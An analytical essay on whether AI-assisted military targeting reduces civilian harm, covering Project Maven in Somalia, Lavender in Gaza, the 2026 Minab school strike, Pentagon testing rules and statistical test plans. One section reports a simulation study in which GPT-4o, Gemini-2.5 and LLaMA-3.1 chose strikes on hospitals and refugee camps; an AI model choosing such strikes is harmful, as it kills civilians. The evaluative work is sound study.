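Drone strikes and crewed strikes were also not fully separate groups, because drones often watched a target that a crewed aircraft then attacked. In Uruzgan in 2010, a drone crew misidentified vehicles that helicopters then fired on, so a count by platform would record a crewed attack. Studies of AI face the same difficulty, because software may find a target that a conventional aircraft then bombs.

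Zenko and Wolf, in *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft?*, used public data and reached an even larger figure, concluding that a drone strike was about thirty times as likely to kill a civilian as a strike by a crewed aircraft. For crewed aircraft they used air campaigns in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan, and for drones they averaged three groups' counts of strikes elsewhere. Duck of Minerva (2016) objected that this compared strikes on battlefields with strikes away from them. E-International Relations adds that both sets of strikes mixed drones and crewed aircraft. Drones carried out about 95% of the strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, while crewed aircraft released 93% of the weapons in Iraq and Syria, and most sources did not record which type of aircraft carried out each strike.

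Zenko and Wolf's counts were also uneven. For Iraq and Syria they averaged Airwars' estimate with the Pentagon's, and Khan and Gopal's later ground investigation found that the official figures for Iraq were far too low. Correcting those figures would shrink the thirtyfold gap. Lewis's comparison is better because it covers one war, one year and one set of military records. It is good evidence that better cameras and more precise missiles did not guarantee safer strikes, though the exact figure of ten is less well supported.

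The ranking of two drone campaigns by civilian deaths could change quickly. Just Security's *New study may explode some myths about drones* notes that civilian deaths from drone strikes in Pakistan fell to almost zero in 2013, while those in Afghanistan reportedly rose by 300%. An evaluation that covers only a new targeting system's first year could easily give a result that is reversed in the second.

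### Project Maven reaches Somalia

Project Maven is the Pentagon programme that brought machine learning into American targeting. Its developers trained algorithms to detect vehicles and people in drone video and other imagery, and combined the results with other intelligence on a single screen. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests over its role. Palantir took over, and many American commands now use its software, the Maven Smart System.

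Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson cited in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026). Its developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so distribution shift should have been less of a problem there than in most places, although footage from one part of a country may not be representative of another.

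Shabibi (2026) examines Airwars' records for the two years on either side of Maven's arrival in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, a version of the same investigation for The Intercept. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The death counts are minimums, and the last row is calculated from the first two.

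| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore explains 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 occurred because each strike killed more people on average.

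That higher rate could be chance. The rate after Maven's arrival was 1.32 times the rate before it. If every death were an independent event, the standard error of the logarithm of that ratio would be

√(1/25 + 1/79) = 0.23

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.84 to 2.07. Deaths per strike may have doubled or may have fallen slightly. Even this interval is too narrow, because deaths are not independent. A missile that hits a family's house may kill eight people at once, so a single strike can shift the rate noticeably.

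Counting harmful strikes instead of deaths avoids some of that problem. The published fractions are consistent with a rise from about 9 harmful strikes out of 64 to about 31 out of 153. The share of strikes that harmed civilians would then have increased by a factor of 1.44, with an interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.9. Deaths per strike also rose, but there are too few data to confirm either increase.

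### What else changed in 2017

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The near-certainty standard, which had probably saved lives in Pakistan, had applied to strikes there until then. The administration loosened the standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm each one caused.

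In The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, a drone pilot who served in Somalia in 2018 said that crews in Afghanistan normally had to meet five conditions before firing, such as the absence of civilians, but that the requirements in Africa were weaker and "a lot of safeguards got left out". Maven's integration lead, Colin Carroll, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free ..." than the better-known American wars. One anonymous pilot's account is limited evidence, but it fits the change in the rules.

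The looser rules came before Maven, so the two years before Maven include some strikes under them. A better analysis would split the record into three periods: strict rules without Maven, loose rules without Maven, and loose rules with Maven. Comparing the last two would hold the written rules fixed. But the middle period lasted only months, so it probably contains too few strikes to give a clear answer.

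Maven may have caused some of the 89 additional strikes, since it was meant to find more targets and speed up the targeting cycle. Deaths from any strikes it caused are part of its effect, and looking only at the rate would leave them out. But if the looser rules produced all the additional strikes, none of those deaths should be counted as Maven's effect. The campaign claim depends on which explanation is right, and the published counts are consistent with both.

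The largest gap in the evidence is that the Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes Maven helped with. If Maven contributed to 30 of the 153 strikes and halved the deaths in those, the overall rate would fall by only about 10%, far too little to notice among so few strikes. If it instead doubled the deaths in those 30, the overall rate would rise by about 20%, which would be just as hard to detect. Shabibi acknowledges in the investigation that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across a large enough sample.

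The way strikes and civilian deaths were counted also changed during these years. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism had gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. Airwars took over the records in spring 2019 and spent nine months reviewing every American action since 2007, which raised the tallies of declared strikes and reported civilian deaths. The review covered both periods, but reports of a strike from the previous year are easier to find than reports from 2016, which may explain some of the apparent rise.

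Official figures cannot fill the gap. The Intercept (2020) found that US Africa Command had internally logged seven reports of American and allied attacks in the first half of 2019 that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. At the time, the command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations, both from the El Buur strike of April 2018, so its official count was zero before Maven was introduced and two afterward.

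Shabibi's headline, that civilian deaths rose when the military adopted AI, accurately describes the sequence of events. The Somali figures also support the article's other main conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. They do not show that Maven made strikes more dangerous than they would otherwise have been, because looser rules could have masked either a large benefit or a large harm from Maven. In Pentagon tests cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, which gives some reason to doubt a large benefit from recognition alone.

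Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to deterring wars and to protecting civilians when wars occur, and that the US military was better prepared to win wars responsibly and precisely. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Palantir's reply included no figures for civilian harm. Palantir joined Maven only after Google withdrew in 2018, so its software cannot account for the earliest strikes in the comparison.

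### What Maven saw at Barisha

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A farm labourer named Barakat lost his right arm, and the two friends who were driving him home from work died.

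Barakat says that all three were civilians. The military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon has not released the results of a second review. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the attack hit the wrong people. A more sensitive system gives commanders more objects to decide about, including civilian cars that nobody would otherwise have noticed. Lewis and Ilachinski's proposed alerts would use the same ability to warn a crew that a car was approaching. The effect on civilians depends on whether the commander treats the detection as a warning or as a target.

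### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's use of AI in Gaza has drawn more attention than Maven, but the public evidence consists mostly of anonymous interviews and official denials. The Gospel, one of the two best-known systems, recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024 that the other, Lavender, scores individuals on how likely they are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

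Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, gave the clearest figures on speed. He told the Israeli news site Ynet that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that in the May 2021 war a machine produced 100 in a day, and the army attacked half of them. These figures support the view that software can remove a shortage of targets, but they don't measure how many of the targets were correct.

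Abraham's sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. About two weeks into the fighting, staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed much wider use of Lavender's lists.

Because the staff sampled people whom Lavender had already selected, 90% is an estimate of its positive predictive value. Applied to the full list, it implies that about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. With a sample of 300, sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 2,500 to 5,000. The army did not necessarily attack all of them.

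There are larger doubts about what the checkers counted as correct. They presumably compared Lavender's selections with other intelligence files, which may have contained the same mistakes. Someone affiliated with Hamas was also not necessarily a fighter, because Hamas ran Gaza's civil government. Some of Abraham's sources said the system had at times flagged police officers and civil defence workers. They also said the threshold for inclusion moved up and down, so a sample taken at one threshold would not be representative of the list at a lower one.

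No comparable accuracy figure exists for the analysts whom Lavender supplemented. Lavender improved on their earlier handmade lists if those were 80% correct, but made classification much worse if they were 98% correct. Judging the classification claim requires both figures, checked in the same way.

Even with an accurate list, most of the danger to bystanders would have remained. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and more than 100 for a senior commander. Suppose an army strikes 1,000 people from a list that is 90% correct, killing each target and an average of two civilian bystanders. The strikes kill 100 misidentified civilians and 2,000 bystanders. Raising the list's accuracy to 99% would save 90 civilians, while reducing the average number of bystanders killed per strike from two to one would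 save 1,000.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute much of this account. They said they do not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. They described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence sources, and said it was not a list of people approved for attack. The IDF also said their procedures require an assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target, and that they do not carry out strikes when the expected harm is excessive.

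The two accounts conflict most over whether analysts made their own decisions. They conflict less over what the software did, since a database that combines sources and ranks people could fit either account. The IDF could resolve part of the dispute by releasing the results of the sample check and the definition of a correct answer, but it has not.

The death toll in Gaza doesn't show whether AI targeting reduces civilian harm either, because deaths can vary widely while an army has such software. If Kochavi's account is right, Israel was already using target-generating software in May 2021. The United Nations counted about 260 Palestinian deaths in that month's 11-day war, or 24 a day. The survey led by Spagat implies about 165 violent deaths a day between October 2023 and early January 2025. Both figures include fighters. The later war also involved a ground invasion, much broader aims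 and reportedly higher casualty cut-offs, and Lavender may have added to the toll.

### The war with Iran and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, describes the war as the first in which the US military used AI on a large scale to select targets. The Maven Smart System, which has Anthropic's language model Claude built in, suggested the first day's roughly 1,000 targets.

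That morning two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from about 150 to at least 175, the figure in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that at least 123 children were killed.

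The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the findings are known through officials who spoke to journalists. Their accounts agree that the main error was an outdated American intelligence record, which listed the site as a military facility after it had become a school. In 2019 an analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main database for planning strikes, where the old entry stayed for almost seven years.

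More detail emerged in September. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Investigators found that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied too heavily on Maven. Some had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

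Other causes lay outside the software. Erfan's summary lists staffing cuts, including cuts to the office responsible for protecting civilians. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated information showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

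The false entry existed before Maven was used in the campaign, and human planners working from the same database could have made the same mistake, so it is misleading to say simply that AI chose the school. A similar error happened without AI in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Military databases had failed to record the embassy's move to a new building.

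AI may still have made the error less likely to be caught, by leaving less time to check each target. Spending an hour rechecking each of 1,000 targets would take 125 analysts an eight-hour shift. But software could also have compared every entry on the list with recent satellite images, which might have revealed the football pitch. Minab is evidence against the way Central Command used the system in this campaign, and a reason to test such software before anyone relies on it.

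One strike, however terrible, cannot establish a rate of harm. There is also no good baseline, because the United States had not fought a campaign of similar size against Iran without the software. The recorded toll may depend more on which deaths officials acknowledge than on any change in accuracy. The Department of War acknowledged 153 civilian deaths worldwide for 2025, so whether it counts the deaths at Minab could determine whether the 2026 total is higher or lower than that.

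### Whose deaths, and whose targets?

Dividing the civilian deaths that Airwars recorded in Iran by the number of American targets would not give a rate of harm for AI-assisted targeting, because the deaths include those caused by Israeli strikes. Emily Tripp of Airwars told Bloomberg that the group had tracked some 300 incidents of civilian harm and found it difficult to tell American strikes from Israeli ones, according to *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (E. Pluribus Unum, 2026), a forum repost of an account of the Bloomberg story.

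An invented death toll shows how large the error could be. Suppose the two forces together killed 1,200 civilians, and that American forces carried out 13,000 strikes, as Kane and Chaudhry report, and Israeli forces 11,000. Dividing all the deaths by the American strikes gives 0.092 deaths per strike. The true American rate depends on how many of the deaths American forces caused:

| Deaths from American strikes | American deaths per strike | How far 0.092 overstates the rate |
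|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.023 | Four times too high |
| 600 | 0.046 | Twice too high |
| 900 | 0.069 | A third too high |

Dividing the 1,200 deaths by all 24,000 strikes gives a valid combined rate of 0.05 deaths per strike. However, that rate covers two armies with different software, rules and targets, so it cannot be used to judge Maven.

The death count and the number it is divided by must cover the same forces, dates and places. The divisor should be engagements, not targets the software suggested. Deaths caused by falling Iranian air-defence missiles would have to be excluded from the count.

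The rates of civilian harm in the Iranian campaign and in Somalia are not directly comparable, because their strike totals cover different kinds of strikes. If American forces had caused all 300 incidents in the Iranian campaign, about 2.3% of their 13,000 strikes would have harmed civilians, against more than 20% in Somalia after Maven arrived. But the Somali total contains strikes that the United States declared or that local sources reported, and local people are more likely to report a strike that killed someone. The Iranian total covers the whole campaign and probably includes many attacks on radars and missile launchers far from any home. A fairer calculation would divide the incidents with credible evidence of American responsibility by the number of American engagements over the same period. This would give a minimum for the American rate, since it would leave out any harmful American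 strike that nobody reported or could attribute.

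## What can testing before use establish?

The records from Somalia, Gaza and Iran cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of looser rules, a bigger war or a neglected database. A test can isolate the software's effect much better, because testers can run the same scene with and without it. They also know who in the scene is a civilian, because they put the civilians there, and nobody dies when the software makes a mistake. But a test measures performance only in the scenes the testers chose, which usually differ from the places where armies fight.

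### Images, simulations, ranges and exercises

The cheapest test uses photographs or video frames in which people have already marked every vehicle and person. Testers withhold some of these images from the developers' training data, run the software on them and count its mistakes. The counts give the software's sensitivity and specificity over thousands of examples, which is direct evidence about the classification claim for both decision-support systems and autonomous weapon systems.

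A test score is reliable only if the test images are labelled correctly. If an analyst labelled a farmer with a long spade as a gunman, software that makes the same mistake is marked correct. The score can also be too high if frames from one drone flight are in both the training set and the test set. Those frames look much alike, so the software is tested on scenes it was trained on. Splitting the images by place and date avoids this.

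In a simulation, testers can create rare or dangerous events, such as a bus pulling up after a weapon has locked on to its target, and run thousands of variations overnight. This makes simulation good for finding failures, but it measures their frequency poorly because the failure rate depends on how often the designers include such events.

A range trial uses the real aircraft and sensors over a mock village, where people play shopkeepers, drivers and fighters. Nobody fires, but the system records what it would have attacked and when, while it is exposed to heat haze, camera shake and a failing radio link. However, the role-players are usually adults who know the script. They don't act like people after a month of bombing, who may hide in a cellar all day or strip scrap metal from a burnt-out tank.

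An exercise adds a headquarters with officers, target lists and deadlines. It offers the best evidence of the four on the campaign claim, because it can show whether a staff approves more strikes when software generates more targets for it. The scenario's writers know where its fictional civilians live, so they could count how many each plan would have killed. Many exercises measure something else. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada of an AI tool that makes recommendations to targeting teams, with the stated aim of reducing the teams' mental workload and speeding up the kill chain.

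Settings can matter as much as the software. The magazine also describes Palantir's check for nearby civilian sites, which searches lists of places such as schools and hospitals within a certain distance of a proposed target. The user chooses the distance, most of the lists and the number of checks. A good result with a 500-metre search and fresh lists would not apply to a 50-metre search with old ones. The check always includes the American military's No Strike List of protected sites, which can be out of date. In a useful exercise, testers would leave several schools off that list and count how many the staff found by other means. Central Command could have run this exercise before the strike on the school in Minab.

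### What American policy requires

The main American rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. The requirements described here are from the 2023 text.

That text requires realistic testing of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, the officials check that the design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". Before fielding, they check that testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves,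 and that someone will monitor it for changes in its surroundings or data. A substantial change to the algorithms, the kinds of target or the places of use can require a new review.

Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects, such as incoming missiles, don't need the senior review if an operator supervises them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision made the procedure clearer without imposing major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

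The directive sets no numerical threshold for passing. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, and a senior official oversees work on minimum standards of risk and reliability. Officials do not have to ask whether the weapon would harm fewer civilians than whatever the army would otherwise use. The directive's definition of an "unintended engagement" includes collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A weapon could therefore meet the standard while killing more civilians than the one it replaced, as long as the extra deaths stayed within those limits.

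These rules cover weapon systems, so they are also poorly suited to software that lists targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should count software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human action, even if it only commands the drones that do the shooting. This definition would still exclude software that produces target lists for a person to approve, so the decision-support systems behind most of the field evidence would not face the strictest review.

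Legal review is a separate check. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the directive requires a preliminary legal review before the senior officials approve development and a completed one before fielding. Lawyers ask, among other things, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a specific military target. They may conclude that a weapon is lawful at sea but not in a town, even if it works exactly as intended.

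Lawyers, however, depend on the testers' results. If every trial took place in a desert, the lawyers have little basis for judging the weapon's use in towns. Their approval also means only that soldiers can use the weapon lawfully. An ordinary unguided bomb can pass the same review, so passing it doesn't show that a weapon would reduce civilian harm.

Outsiders can seldom tell how strictly officials apply these requirements. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) expressed concern about the risks of any update that shortened testing. According to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a draft Senate defence bill would write the existing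 review and testing criteria into law. However, the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office's funds by two-thirds. The House version of the bill is less specific, and in the summer of 2026 it was uncertain whether the Senate's text would pass.

### Three hundred clean trials

Suppose that a weapon goes through a number of trials without attacking a single civilian. Its true error rate could still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. If the chance of a harmful error in each trial is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the highest error rate that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time:

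(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a system makes no errors in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its error rate, *p*, is close to 3/*n* when that bound is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Thirty trials without an error put the bound at about 10%, and 300 put it at about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free trials.

Requiring a weapon to make no harmful errors in testing can also reject a good one. A weapon that makes such an error in only 0.1% of trials has a 26% chance of making at least one in 300 trials. Testers can allow a few errors if they run more trials. To show an error rate below 1%, they need 473 trials if they allow one error and 628 if they allow two. A weapon with a true error rate of 0.1% has about a 97% chance of passing the 628-trial test.

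The rule is valid only if the trials are independent. Suppose a weapon makes 30 runs over each of ten mock villages. If the software mistakes a market awning in one village for a rocket launcher, it will probably do so on all 30 runs there. In the worst case, the 300 runs provide only as much information as ten independent trials, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%.

Each trial must also include civilians the weapon could harm. If civilians appear in only 30 of the 300 trials, testers learn nothing from the other 270 about whether the weapon avoids harming them. A weapon that never fires would also pass, so testers need to count how many real targets it attacks. The directive similarly explains that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

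A system's measured error rate depends on what counts as one trial. If a drone wrongly attacks 0.1% of the civilian vehicles it flies over, its manufacturer can correctly report 99.9% specificity. But if the drone flies over 50 civilian vehicles on each mission, and its errors are independent, it will attack at least one of them on 4.9% of missions, or about one in twenty.

Comparing a test result with a record from a real war can mislead. Thirty-six trials without civilian harm would put the upper bound below 8%, the share of strikes that harmed civilians in Pakistan after 2011. That would not show the weapon was safer than those drone crews, because the 8% includes strikes that harmed people nobody had seen inside buildings, and many range trials use empty buildings. Crews and software need to be tested on the same scenes. If crews made harmful errors in 10% of scenes and the software in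 5%, testers would need about 435 scenes for each, using separate samples, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Why the battlefield is different

All these figures apply in the field only if the trials resemble the war. Suppose a system makes harmful errors in 0.5% of trials in clear air and 10% in dust. If testers run 95% of their trials in clear air, the overall error rate is about 1%. If half of the fighting takes place in dust, the rate in the field is 5.25%, although the software hasn't changed. This is a simple case of distribution shift, and testers can correct for it if they know the field conditions and report the error rate for each one separately.

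Other shifts are harder to correct for because testers may not have thought of them. Snow covers the tracks and outlines that help software recognise a vehicle. A program trained on intact towns may classify a house with half its roof missing as abandoned, even if families have moved into the ground floor.

Enemies also change their behaviour deliberately. If the software looks for military trucks, fighters can switch to bread vans. At first the software will miss more fighters. The army may then retrain it to flag bread vans, which puts civilians who drive them at risk. Even a carefully measured laboratory accuracy figure may not hold against an enemy who can learn what the software looks for.

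In December 2017, Defense One reported on Project Maven's first trials in the Middle East, which used video from a small ScanEagle drone. After a few days, the software identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60% of the time. After just over a week and several updates, it was correct about 80% of the time. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the project, explained that a new location might have animals that the training videos lacked, more scrub or fewer buildings. The improvement shows that developers can quickly fix some of the errors caused by a new location, but also that the first days of use may be the most dangerous.

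The gap was larger in an experimental US Air Force target-recognition system, which Defense One described in December 2021. Major General Daniel Simpson said its developers first gave it data from a sensor looking at a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. They then gave it data from another sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly above. The system was right perhaps 25% of the time but was 90% confident in its answers.

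The system's false confidence is worse than its low accuracy, because an officer who had ordered it to report only matches above 85% confidence would still have received many wrong ones. Testers should therefore check that the system is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. They should repeat the check with sensors and places that are new to the system.

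Later figures are scarce. In a 2024 comparison, human analysts scored 84% and Maven about 60%. Bloomberg reported the same year that Maven's accuracy could fall below 30% in snow. CSIS notes that the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a formal programme in March 2026. The current version may be much better. None of these figures measures civilian harm, since a single accuracy percentage doesn't separate missed tanks from tractors labelled as tanks. They do show that a score from one place or season can be badly wrong in another.

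### Language models in simulated wars

The language models now entering military planning need different tests, because they can propose whole courses of action as well as recognise objects. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, by Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute, tested how OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 chose targets in a simulation. The study concerns decision support, but the models chose actions in the simulation without human approval.

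Each simulation began with an air conflict among six invented countries, all played by the same model. In each of 14 turns, every country chose three actions from a menu of 30. The menu had five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and 15 steps short of a strike, including messages, diplomacy and cyber operations. Another language model summarised the results of each turn. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times with each model, with ten runs each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

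The first of the four metrics counts strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and the second counts strikes on dual-use targets. The other two use an assumed death toll for each target, based on the average of three real attacks. A bridge counts as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. The third metric is the average toll per strike on a civilian or dual-use target, and the fourth is the toll of the worst such strike in each simulation, averaged over all simulations.

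| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with at least one such strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average assumed deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average assumed deaths per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

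LLaMA-3.1 also scored significantly higher than GPT-4o for its worst strikes. The number of civilian strikes differed significantly only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. The region made little difference to civilian strikes. Assumed deaths per strike rose over time for all three models, which is a good reason to test a model through a long crisis rather than with a single question.

The models chose civilian targets far less often than random choice would have. Six countries taking three actions over 14 turns make 252 choices, and random choices would have included about 42 strikes on civilian targets. Even LLaMA-3.1 made fewer than four. Still, the menu labelled these targets plainly, so a model that chose the refugee camp could not have mistaken it for a barracks. Any such choice is alarming in software that advises commanders.

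The average death toll per strike, like other per-strike rates, can fall while total deaths rise. A model that attacks one hospital scores 210, but if it also attacks nine bridges, its average falls to 25.5 while the total rises to 255. The benchmark would be more useful if it reported the total.

Drinkall acknowledges that a menu in which about half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that the study has no human baseline. The study therefore cannot show whether officers given the same menu would have done better. Thirty runs are also too few to estimate rates precisely. Gemini-2.5 attacked a civilian target in about 5 of its 30 runs, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 34%. All three models are now old, and the study did not test versions that developers had adapted for military use, so its method is now more useful than its ranking of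 the models.

Public testing has not kept up with military use. According to Shoker and Dorsey's *Testing the Limits*, language models helped to identify and prioritise targets in Iran, but the leading companies' safety tests leave out international law and military decision support. They argue that testers should examine the model together with its data, screen, operators and deadlines, because a model that does well on fixed questions may do badly when staff have to process thousands of its answers.

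The US government may introduce official tests. LawAI reports that the defence act for 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. The White House memorandum gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for review, with publication "where appropriate". Neither requirement, as described, includes a measure of civilian harm.

### Can the software recognise a red cross?

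Protected emblems are promising to test because the right answer is usually clear. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark people and objects that the law protects, and deliberately attacking them is a war crime. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* reports that the Pentagon has no specific requirement for targeting software to recognise humanitarian workers. It proposes a pass/fail test that the software fails if it recommends a strike when a protected emblem is present. Before deployment, commanders would also have to confirm that testers had checked the system against the aid groups and civilian conditions in the area.

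The article suggests that military training data may treat emblems as background, and that aid convoys can resemble military ones because they use armoured vehicles, radios and guarded compounds. It also suggests that software trained to spot car bombs may have contributed to two strikes on civilian cars loaded with water jugs, one in Kabul in 2021 and one in southern Lebanon in 2023, though outsiders can't know how those targets were selected. The test is worth running even if software played no part in those strikes, because it takes few resources and the software might fail it.

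A good test of emblem recognition would show the software the same truck with and without an emblem, in dust, at night and with the emblem partly hidden. It should use the sensors the weapon will carry, since a painted cross may barely show up on a thermal camera. Many aid groups use their own logos, so testers would need to include the logos of groups that work in the area.

Fighters sometimes break the law by using a protective emblem to escape attack, so an army might reasonably want a person to decide such cases. The test could require a decision-support system to give a warning and not recommend the strike until an officer reviews it. An autonomous weapon would have to hold its fire. Passing the test would help medical staff and aid workers, but most civilians carry no emblem.

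### Ninety-seven percent faster

Shoker and Dorsey report that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence developed a map layer of the civilian environment for the Maven Smart System, along with an AI assistant. According to the Pentagon, these tools cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97% in an Army exercise, but nobody has independently verified the figure.

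Even if the 97% figure is exact, it measures speed, which is consistent with both harmful and helpful outcomes. Suppose an analyst used to take an hour to confirm what a building was and now takes 1.8 minutes, or 97% less. In an eight-hour shift, the analyst can check about 267 buildings instead of eight. If 2% of the old answers were wrong and 5% of the new ones are, the number of mistakes per shift rises from 0.16 to about 13. If accuracy is unchanged, the analyst could use the time saved to recheck old entries and find schools that the database still lists as barracks.

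The exercise's organisers could have tested this by hiding 100 schools, clinics and occupied homes in the data, then counting how many the staff found with and without the new tools. They could also have counted the strikes that the staff cancelled or changed as a result.

### A test plan with pass marks

A developer who chooses the pass mark after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the system meets. The following plan sets the marks beforehand for a hypothetical autonomous drone that attacks rocket launchers and armoured vehicles on roads in and around a town. A sortie counts as harmful if the drone chooses to attack a civilian, or a real target with a civilian inside the area its warhead would endanger.

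| Stage | Trials | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | 6,300 independent scenes with civilian vehicles, from places and seasons absent from the training data | No more than 2 civilian vehicles classified as targets |
| Protected emblems | 3,000 independent scenes, including dirty and partly hidden emblems | No protected vehicle classified as a target |
| Simulation | 100,000 runs with varied weather, damage and disguises | No overall mark; any condition with harm in more than 1% of runs goes to the range or becomes off limits |
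| Range trials | 630 sorties in each of four conditions (clear day, night, dust and rubble), with civilians present every time | No more than 2 harmful sorties in each condition, and at least 80% of real targets attacked |
| Comparison with drone crews | The same 2,520 range scenes | Fewer harmful sorties than the crews, with the whole 95% interval for the difference below zero, and at least as many real targets attacked |
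| Exercises | 20 staffs, each playing two matched campaigns, one with the drone and one without, in random order | Fewer civilian deaths with the drone for the same military objectives, with the whole 95% interval below zero |

Meeting the first two marks puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 0.1% per scene, and passing the range trials puts it at 1% per sortie in each condition. Requiring 300 error-free sorties in each condition would take fewer flights, but a drone with a true error rate of 0.1% would then have only a 30% chance of passing in all four conditions. With 630 sorties and two permitted errors in each condition, its chance is about 90%. The range trials would take 84 days at 30 sorties a day, which is worth the expense because the alternative is to learn the error rate by using the drone over a real town.

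The crews in the comparison should have the same video and rules as the drone, and as much time as each target allows. Without the crews, the plan could show that the drone is fairly safe but not that it is safer than people. The exercises are the weakest stage, because testing 20 staffs would reveal only a large difference and the exercise writers have to invent how the enemy responds. The exercises are still worth running because the earlier stages cannot show whether having the drone leads commanders to order more attacks.

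Testers who don't work for the developer should choose the scenes, keep them secret, and limit the number of attempts. A drone with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the range trials in any one condition by luck, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The testers should record every attempt and restart the trials after any substantial change to the software.

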